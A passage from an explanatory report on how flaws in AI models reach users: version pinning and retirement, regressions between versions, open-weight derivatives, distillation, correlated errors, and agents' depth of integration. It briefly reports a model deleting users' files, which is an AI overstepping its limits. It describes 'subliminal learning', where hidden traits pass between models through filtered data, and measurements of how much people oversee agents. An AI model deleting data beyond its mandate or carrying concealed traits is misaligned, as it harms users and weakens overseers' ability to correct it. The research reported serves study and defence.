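| The application reads the answer | Code that misreads it | Checks can stop a flaw, and poor error handling can hide one | The pharmacy, if it keeps records |

Error handling is a particular danger because programmers often write code that returns a default answer when something goes wrong. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) describes an application for identifying breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its provider shut down the model. If the pharmacy's default were "no interaction found", the customer would see only a green tick and could not tell that the system had checked nothing.

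A cloud company can also change the model without any change to the pharmacy's code. When a developer retires a model with less than 30 days' notice, Databricks, a data and cloud company, tries to redirect requests to a similar version for the rest of the 30 days. It does so only if the replacement costs the same and is backward compatible, meaning that existing software should still work with it. Customers further down the chain may not know which version they started with. In a forum thread, *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a customer of the programming platform Replit had to ask whether Replit used a fixed version of GPT-4o or a name that could later point to a different version.

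### Names that move and names that stay fixed

A developer chooses a model by putting its name in the application's code. A moving name points to whichever version the provider has most recently assigned to it. A fixed name is meant to point to the same version for as long as that version is available. Using a fixed name is called version pinning.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
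| Example of a moving name | "chat-latest" | "claude-opus-4-5" | "gemini-flash-latest" |
| Example of a fixed name | "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" | "claude-sonnet-4-6" | "gemini-3.8-flash" |
| Notice of retirement | At least six months for most models, three for specialised ones, about two weeks for previews | At least 60 days | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 for Gemini 4 Argon |
| After retirement | Requests fail | Requests fail | Requests often go to a newer model |

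Between June and November 2026, an application that used OpenAI's "chat-latest" got a new model every six to nine weeks. Anthropic's moving names stay within one model version, so "claude-opus-4-5" can move to a newer release of Opus 4.5 but never to Opus 4.6. In 2025, such names typically moved within a week of a new release, according to Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*.

Developers can't tell fixed model names from moving ones by looking for a date. Anthropic dropped dates from its fixed names with the Claude 4.6 generation, and warns that many people mistake the new names for moving ones. In May 2025, Google pointed the dated name "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" to a newer version.

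Pinning does not protect against faults in the software around the model, such as the infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. Developers also get repairs to that software without changing their applications' code, as they did when OpenAI fixed its September image bug.

### What happens when a version retires

An application that requests a retired Claude model gets a "not found" error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Notice can be shorter than the usual minimum. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on 14 January. Its schedule gave no reason for the short notice. Governments can cut the time further. The United States forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release.

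Google used to switch retired models off too. In late 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off". But on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google listed it as deprecated and began sending its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December. This keeps many applications running, but on a model their owners may never have tested. Google also warned of changes that could break existing code, so some requests may fail anyway.

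Resellers set their own dates for retiring models. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled the end of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May, 45 days before Anthropic retired it. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, normally gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found that one of Google's two developer platforms listed a date of 20 October 2026 and the other listed none.

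### What changes between versions

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which drew wide attention to changes between versions. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98 percent to 2 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. A model that switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same collapse without being any worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues then added numbers that were not prime and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84 to 51 percent. They also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the June version put around its code and that the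 test did not remove. An application that ran the model's output directly would have broken even if the model had not become worse at programming.

OpenAI's developer documentation (*Backward compatibility*, 2025 copy) lists changes in behaviour between versions as backward compatible, and recommends pinning versions and testing.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested for these changes more carefully. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and changed no setting except the model's name. They counted performance on a question as reliably worse only if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

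| Upgrade and test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5, knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5, following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
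| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol, following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

The first upgrade raised the average score on all three tests, but the model did reliably worse on 5 to 8 percent of the questions. An application that depends on one of those questions gets worse despite the higher average. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their method found essentially no reliable changes, so chance explains very little of the result. But they chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent, because a change can't show up on questions that every model always gets right. The shares would probably be lower for routine tasks.

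Almost all of Sol's 3.9-point drop in instruction following disappeared when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format could fail.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7 percent of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. Going back to an older version can also lose correct judgements. With one set of instructions, Llama 3 misjudged 21.8 percent of the cases that Llama 3.1 had judged correctly. A rollback that removes a flaw can therefore also break something that depends on the new version.

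*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer or a large shift from the old one, can predict which answers an update will make worse. Across six updates of small open-weight models, no sign worked best for every task and update. Some were useful enough for deciding which requests to send back to the old model, but many of them need access to a model's internal values, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Sending requests back also becomes impossible when the provider retires the old version.

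### How developers pin and migrate

Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, searched 200 open-source systems for risky ways of calling a language model. In 72 (36 percent), they found calls that used a model name without a fixed version. A manual check of 23 of these detections confirmed 22. The other 128 systems may also contain such calls, since the researchers did not measure how many cases their tool missed.

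Kim used changes to public code on the code-sharing site GitHub to study what developers do when a pinned model version is retired. An estimated 82 percent of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Popular projects migrated no faster than obscure ones, and projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late the next time.

A late migration does not always mean the application had broken. Among the late migrations that Kim's reviewers confirmed, 40 percent were repairs to working products, while 45 percent looked like planned changes and mentioned no failure. Some of the applications may not have been in use. Kim also could not count projects whose developers never migrated.

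Longer notice seems to reduce late migrations. For models that Anthropic retired with 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of migrations were late, compared with 13 percent for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Across the OpenAI and Anthropic retirements, doubling the notice was associated with a drop of more than 60 percent in the odds of a late migration. The Assistants API may exaggerate the effect, because developers had to rewrite code to leave it instead of changing a model name, which gave them more reason to plan. One early OpenAI vision model had six months' notice, but 97 percent of migrations from it were still late.

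### The trade-off in numbers

A moving name delivers a new flaw to every application that uses it at once, and delivers the fix equally fast. Pinning delays both.

This example has 10,000 applications, of which 4,000 use a moving name and 6,000 pin the current version. The migration rate follows Kim's figures for late fixes, which are 9 percent within a week, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months. In the first case, the provider releases a flawed version on day 0 and withdraws it on day 5, before any pinned application adopts it. In the second case, the current version has a previously unnoticed flaw, and the provider releases a corrected version on day 0.

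| | Applications exposed to the new flaw | Applications exposed to the old flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Just before day 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Day 0 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Day 7 | 0 | 5,460 |
| Day 30 | 0 | 4,380 |
| Day 90 | 0 | 2,700 |

Exposure to the new flaw would jump to 4,000 applications, stay there for five days, and then drop to zero. Exposure to the old flaw would drop from 10,000 applications to 6,000 on the day of the fix and then decline slowly, with more than a quarter of all the applications still exposed after three months.

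Multiplying applications by days gives 20,000 application-days of exposure to the new flaw. The total for the old flaw is about 366,000, counting from the fix and assuming a steady rate of change between the rows of the table. Pinning prevented 30,000 application-days of exposure to the new flaw, because 6,000 applications avoided five days each, but it caused all 366,000 for the old flaw. If the two kinds of flaw were equally harmful, new ones would have to be about twelve times as common for pinning to prevent as much harm as it causes.

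That result depends heavily on how fast the provider withdraws the flawed version. If that took 61 days instead of five, pinning would prevent as much exposure to the flaw in the first case as it would add in the second. The migration rate is also uncertain. Kim measured it after shutdowns, when many applications had stopped working, and developers may be slower to replace a version that still seems fine. A public warning about a dangerous flaw could make them faster.

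The provider can end the remaining exposure itself. If it shut down the flawed version after two weeks, about 5,100 applications would stop working that day. If it instead sent their requests to the corrected version, as Google now often does, they would keep running but would be exposed to any new flaws in that version, which their owners had pinned to avoid.

An application's owner can reduce both risks by pinning a version, testing each new one soon after release, and moving a small share of traffic to it first. This takes more work than changing the model name, and the owner has to know there is a reason to hurry.

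### What an application's owner lacks

OpenAI's and Anthropic's notice periods apply to model retirements, not flaws. OpenAI reported the image bug in its changelog on the day it announced the fix, and advised customers to rerun their tests and retry any affected work. The pharmacy would have learned of the bug only if someone there read the changelog.

Even retirement notices can fail to reach developers. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those who use a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves. Kim notes that an email may go to a contractor who set up the account. Kim also found several developers who learned of a retirement from the error message.

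After a flaw is found, the owner needs a list of the people it affected. Anthropic's customers can download their usage by model and by API key, the credential an application uses to identify itself. That shows how many requests went to the flawed version, but not which patients got a bad answer. For that, the pharmacy would need its own record of each customer, answer, time and version. If it used a moving name, it would also have to match the times against the provider's changelog to find which version answered. Keeping such records creates a privacy risk, particularly when the questions are about health.

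The owner also needs a tested replacement. Only 4.5 percent of the code changes in Kim's data mentioned a set of tests in their description, although 11 percent added at least a line of testing code. Running each test once isn't enough. Xu and Wu cite a study of small open-weight models in which single runs missed 42 percent of the questions whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25 percent of those whose results had not.

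Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, are the hardest to replace, and they shut down along with the model they are based on. In Kim's data, migrating an application with a fine-tuned model took a median of 693 new lines of code, compared with six for an application that only sends prompts. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI will block all customers from starting new training through its self-service system, so they will not be able to rebuild these models there.

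### Maps of who depends on what

A public map of which products use which models would let a provider or regulator trace a flaw to the products it might affect. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University tried to build one in *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), which linked each dataset, model and application to the others it depended on. Someone who found a fault in a dataset could trace it to the models trained on that dataset, and then to the applications built on those models.

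In March 2023 the map had 262 entries from 63 organisations, joined by 356 links. The researchers compiled it largely by hand from public information, so it covered well-known products far better than small uses such as a pharmacy's help page. A map for tracing flaws would also need to show which model version each link used and when, and it would go out of date whenever a provider pointed an existing model name to a new version.

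Later projects are larger, but most concentrate on open-weight models and leave out commercial APIs. Kim's review describes LLMSCBench, which links thousands of open-source applications, models and datasets, and HuggingGraph, which traces the ancestry of models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Kim's own data connects applications to particular hosted models, but only where a developer published the code and named the retired model when replacing it.

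No public map in Kim's review fills that gap. The provider knows its direct customers, the cloud company knows the customers it resells to, and each application's owner knows its users. Someone would have to combine all three sets of records to find everyone who received answers from one flawed version.

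## How flaws reach copies and rival models

The provider of a hosted model can shut down a flawed version for everyone, even if it cannot list the people affected. The developer of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded. A flaw can also pass into a competitor's model if the competitor trains on the flawed model's answers. Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistakes, so switching to a rival does not always help.

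### Copies that the developer cannot recall

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most widely used model family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 325 million downloads of Qwen models by September 2025 and 942 million by March 2026.

Many people who download a model change it and publish the result. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if its maker started from the other's weights and trained them further, merged them with a third model's or compressed them. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen. By August it counted 151,448, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new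 derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of the year. At that rate, if every Qwen model had the same flaw, about 1,400 new derivatives would inherit it each week until someone noticed. A flaw in a single version would reach far fewer, since Alibaba has released more than 460 models.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that fetches it once and serves a million customers adds one. Totals also depend on the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, two generations of Meta's open-weight models, but Lambert and Brand report only 476 million for the entire Llama family from late 2023 to March 2026.

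Both counts suggest that old models stay in use, since Meta released Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2024. But engagement with an open model lasts only about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so many people who still run an old model may never see a warning on its page.

Correcting a model doesn't fix its derivatives until their makers rebuild them. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives across several generations. Someone using a great-grandchild of Granite might not know that IBM's warning applied to it, particularly because a third of the models had no documentation page and documentation tended to get shorter from parent to child.

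Further training can remove a model's flaws or add new ones, so a derivative does not always share its parent's flaws. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) flagged 16,977 models on Hugging Face as vulnerable. Of these, 3,765 had a named parent model, but only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. Inheritance therefore explains few of these vulnerabilities, at least among models with a named parent. Of all the flagged models, 136 had children, 419 in total.

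Open weights also help when something goes wrong, because outsiders can examine the model directly and repair it without waiting for the developer. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), for example, offers a patch for small open-weight models that have lost some of their safety training through later fine-tuning, and it requires no retraining. Users can also keep a trusted version indefinitely, whereas a pinned version of a hosted model lasts only until the provider retires it. But each user has to choose to install a repair, and people who want the harmful behaviour will not.

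### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion is a family of open-weight image generators trained on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned pictures. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024). LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it down, then published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this didn't change models already trained on the original.

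The Stanford researcher David Thiel therefore wanted websites to stop offering the older versions of Stable Diffusion (Fortune, 2023). Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months, until the American company Runway removed it in late August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, so the abuse images may not have been the reason.

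It is also unclear how much the images contributed to the model's ability to produce such material. They made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries, and a model might combine what it learned from adult pornography and from ordinary pictures of children.

The deletion mainly affected people who had no saved copy. On Hugging Face, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told other users in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down* that the model was gone and that they should use another. Anyone who had already saved the files could keep making images, including illegal ones. Models derived from it also remained. More than two years later, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four models fine-tuned from it in an experiment on tracing the ancestry of image generators.

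Such tracing could help find derivatives with no listed parent model. The researchers gave 18 models the same captions and compared the models' "fingerprints" with their known family tree. The correlation was 0.46, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the model pairs. That is strong enough to suggest that two models are related, but too weak to prove it.

### Training on another model's answers

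In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's mistakes, such as the wrong dose of a drug, and will keep them even after the teacher's developer has corrected the teacher. The student's developer can catch some of these mistakes by checking the training data.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instruct the teacher to love a particular animal, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and keep only the answers that consist entirely of numbers in the right format. They then train the student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these answers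 and ask it questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in an open-weight Qwen model. Nief and colleagues found it for more animals in Qwen. Before training, 8.9 percent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, up to 50.4 percent did with Qwen's default system prompt, and up to 97.9 percent with a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

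Cloud and colleagues did not find this transfer between models that had started from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical explanation. Suppose a small change to the teacher's weights gave it a preference for wolves. The same change also slightly alters the numbers it generates. Training a student with the same original weights to reproduce those numbers moves its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student acquires the preference too. A model with different original weights needs a different adjustment to learn the same numbers.

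In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how strict this condition is, using Pythia and OLMo, families of small models whose members differ in known ways. They also trained control students on numbers from a teacher with no special preference. The table gives the share of students that named the chosen animal more often than the highest-scoring control did, and how much the preference typically rose among those students.

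| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is far weaker. The last column overstates the effect in the weaker cases because it leaves out the students that did not beat the controls.

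Tang and colleagues also found one reason why filtering fails. The signal can lie in how often numbers appear across thousands of lists, so no single list contains anything suspicious. They replaced the numbers in the training lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher began its lists with each number. In Pythia, these lists still transferred 40 to 92 percent of the preference. In OLMo, they transferred only 5 to 36 percent, so something else must carry most of the preference there.

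The effect may be too fragile to matter much in practice. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. The preference disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, although Tang and colleagues did get it to transfer that way in a small Pythia model. The preference also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers did so in only 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. A fondness for wolves is also harmless, so these experiments are weak evidence about dangerous traits.

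The risk of hidden transfer is probably greatest within one model family, such as when a company uses one model to write training data for another built on the same base. A rival's model usually has a different base, but rivals train on ordinary text, which can carry much more than numbers can. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered text.

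### How common distillation is

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of requests, but accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

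The agencies allege that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models in late 2025. If they are right, an error in Claude's answers could have entered Qwen, and from there its derivatives, without Anthropic or the derivatives' makers knowing. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw along that path.

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. This cannot be right as written, because OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) says that the accusations do not measure how much the wider Chinese industry relies on distillation. They are better evidence of heavy use by several leading developers than of how common distillation is overall.

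The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so the copier gains less. This would deliberately put flaws into a rival's model, where they could reach users who had no part in the copying. A company that mistook an honest customer for a copier would give that customer worse answers too.

### When separate models make the same mistake

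In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. If every employer in a town screens applicants with the same model, a single mistake about an applicant can keep that person from getting a job with any of them. Using models from different companies should prevent this, but only if the models make different mistakes.

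Suppose three models each fail on 1 percent of questions. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the questions, or one in a million. Now suppose that some questions defeat all three models, perhaps because the same false claim appears all over the internet, and that the rest of their failures are independent:

| Share of each model's failures that all three have in common | All three fail, per million questions | At least two fail, per million questions |
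|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 300 |
| 1% | 100 | 390 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the models share even 1% of their failures, they all fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. If they share 20%, they all fail together 2,000 times as often. A majority vote still helps in that case, since at least two models fail on 2,200 questions per million, while a single model fails on 10,000. With independent models, at least two would fail on only 300.

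Language models have many errors in common. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set, which was given to 71 models, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which was given to 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

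Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that progress may make the remaining errors more alike. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who took the same test would probably also agree more often than chance.

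This measure also starts from questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often they fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in programs written by twelve models. If two programs each fail 10 of 100 tests independently, they should have about one failed test in common (10 × 10 ÷ 100). The programs shared far more failures than this formula predicts. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing different models worked better than using one model several times.

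Choosing models for their variety may do little to prevent shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the most diverse groups of models with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Using a variety of models can also mean using worse ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right.

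Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the 20 percent were rejected correctly, because an applicant without the right skills should be rejected everywhere.

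Some economic models are more reassuring about monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the maximum loss in one kind of hiring market when firms follow the same advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. Kim and colleagues cite an argument that applicants may gain on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers can choose the one they prefer. But these results concern totals and averages, which can look good even when every firm rejects the same people.

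A second model helps more with a fault in one company's software than with a widespread misconception. Models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share the misconception. But the image bug that OpenAI fixed in September 2026 would not have affected an application that sent its pictures to Claude. A hospital that has another company's model ready can also keep working if the first provider has to withdraw its own.

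## Whether number of users or depth of integration matters more

A hospital that builds a model into its drug-ordering system counts as one customer, and so does a shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions. Customer and user counts are therefore a poor measure of how much damage a flaw in the model can do in any one place.

One view is that the number of users determines how harmful a flaw is, because any of them may run into it. A flaw in a chatbot with a billion users can harm more people in a day than a flaw in a specialist tool could in years. The other view is that harm depends more on depth of integration, which is how much a model can read, change, spend or send without a person checking. An error in a model's advice does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas a deeply integrated model can pay the wrong supplier before anyone notices the error.

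In the harm formula, more users increase the number of interactions, and deeper integration increases the average harm per failure. Doubling either the interactions or the average harm doubles the expected harm. But harm per failure varies far more than user counts do, since one failure may waste a minute of someone's time and another may cost a company billions of dollars.

### What makes one failure expensive

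The average harm per failure has three parts:

average harm per failure = chance that no check stops it × damage in each affected system × number of systems affected

The first part depends on who sees the output before it takes effect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule may look it up before filing, but an agent that files the return itself may have no reviewer. The second part depends on permissions. An agent that can only read a database can leak its contents but can't delete them. The third part grows when other software relies on the result. For example, a wrong address in a customer database can send both the bill and the delivery to the wrong place.

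The three factors are not independent, so multiplying their averages can misstate the harm. It can overstate the harm because companies tend to add checks where errors would do the most damage, or understate it if the most damaging errors are the hardest to notice.

### A popular chatbot and 10,000 business agents

Take a chatbot with 500 million users who each send three messages a day, and 10,000 business agents that each take 200 actions a day and can move money or alter records. Both fail once in a million interactions. All the numbers are invented:

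| | Chatbot | Business agents |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions a day | 1.5 billion | 2 million |
| Failures a day | 1,500 | 2 |
| Chance that no check stops a failure | 20% | 50% |
| Damage in each affected system | $50 | $20,000 |
| Systems affected | 1 | 3 |
| Average harm per failure | $10 | $30,000 |
| Expected harm a day | $15,000 | $60,000 |

The agents do four times as much financial harm as the chatbot, even though the chatbot fails 750 times as often. The chatbot harms far more people, about 300 a day, while an average of one agent failure a day gets past the checks. The ranking by financial harm would reverse if reviewers caught 90 percent of the agents' failures instead of half, because the agents' expected harm would fall to 12,000 dollars a day, less than the chatbot's.

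The agents could also all fail at once. Suppose every business starts using a new invoice format on the same day, and the model misreads it, so each agent fails once. At the same average failure rate, this would happen about once in 14 years. The expected harm per day would not change, but the bad day would cost $300 million. With 1,000 agents it would cost $30 million, so reach matters here too.

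Harm from a chatbot is not always as mild as in the earlier example. A chatbot with no authority to act can still contribute to a death if someone in a suicidal crisis follows its advice. The user carries out the action, and there may be nobody else to check it.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025 hackers stole data from many companies through Drift, a Salesloft AI chatbot that businesses put on their websites to find sales leads. Customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, which store sales records, and the hackers obtained the digital keys to those connections. Google's security researchers knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*. Salesloft had more than 5,000 customers (Krebs on Security, 2025), so the breach may have reached up to one in seven of them.

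The breach also went beyond Salesforce. In a 28 August update to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) advised every Drift customer to treat all keys stored with the service as potentially compromised. Customers could also connect Drift to their accounts with hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

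Salesloft traced the breach to hackers who had got into one of its own accounts months earlier, according to SecurityWeek. Nothing the chatbot wrote caused the theft, and an ordinary web form with the same connections could have exposed the same data. The scale of the breach depended on both the number of users and the depth of integration. The hackers would have gained little from Drift if it had been unable to read customers' records, and they would have reached only one company's data if only one company had used it.

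### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from one company, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had spent five months getting into employees' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help take over two more engineers' computers. Nine days later they emptied several of the exchange's wallets. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

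Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that no other step in the attack needed AI. He lists an overly broad permission among the causes. Neither account describes a wrong answer or a malfunction by the model, so the tool may have worked as designed, but for the attackers. It is also unclear whether they could have succeeded without it.

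The 700 organisations in the Drift breach would have had to lose an average of nine million dollars each to match Binance's loss. The tool in the Binance case had a tiny reach because it was meant only for Binance's staff, but it led towards computers from which people could control enormous sums.

Both cases are better evidence of the danger of connections than of the danger of flawed models. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of users' files in July 2026 is a closer example of harm from a model's own errors. How much each user lost depended on what they had allowed the model to change.

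### How much authority agents have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on integration depth. It examined 998,481 tool calls that Claude made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running code or sending a message.

About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

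These figures are reassuring about typical use but less informative about the dangerous case, an irreversible action with no safeguard. In a million calls, 8,000 would be irreversible and 200,000 would have no visible safeguard. If the two were unrelated, 1,600 calls would fall in both groups, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm. For example, a hospital can correct an allergy error in a patient's record, but that won't help a patient who has already been given the drug.

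Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could see only its own side of each exchange. A person may have reviewed an action later without the data showing it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered were real.

People also check less as they gain experience. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. On the API, people were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for the most complex ones, where errors are often hardest to spot.

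Anthropic argues that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way. They interrupted it in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for newer users. Interrupting works for a programming task that takes half an hour, but it is less useful for a payment, which may go through before anyone can stop it.

A later study by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

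### Which work tasks involve AI

Outside software, most workers still seem to use AI as a helper. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers, in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, about which of their main tasks they used AI for. For two in five tasks, more than 20 percent of the people who do the task used AI for it. The share did not exceed 70 percent for any task.

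The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow". "Shallow" here means that few tasks have very high adoption, which is different from integration depth. Someone who asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet and someone whose agent edits the company's accounts would both count as using AI for the task.

Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people. The researchers suggest that liability may discourage use where that work involves care or safety, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are serious. But use was among the highest in business and finance occupations, where a mistake can involve large sums. Workers who used AI for one task were more likely to use it for others, so the survey may understate how far AI will spread within jobs that already involve some use of it.

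### What financial regulators fear

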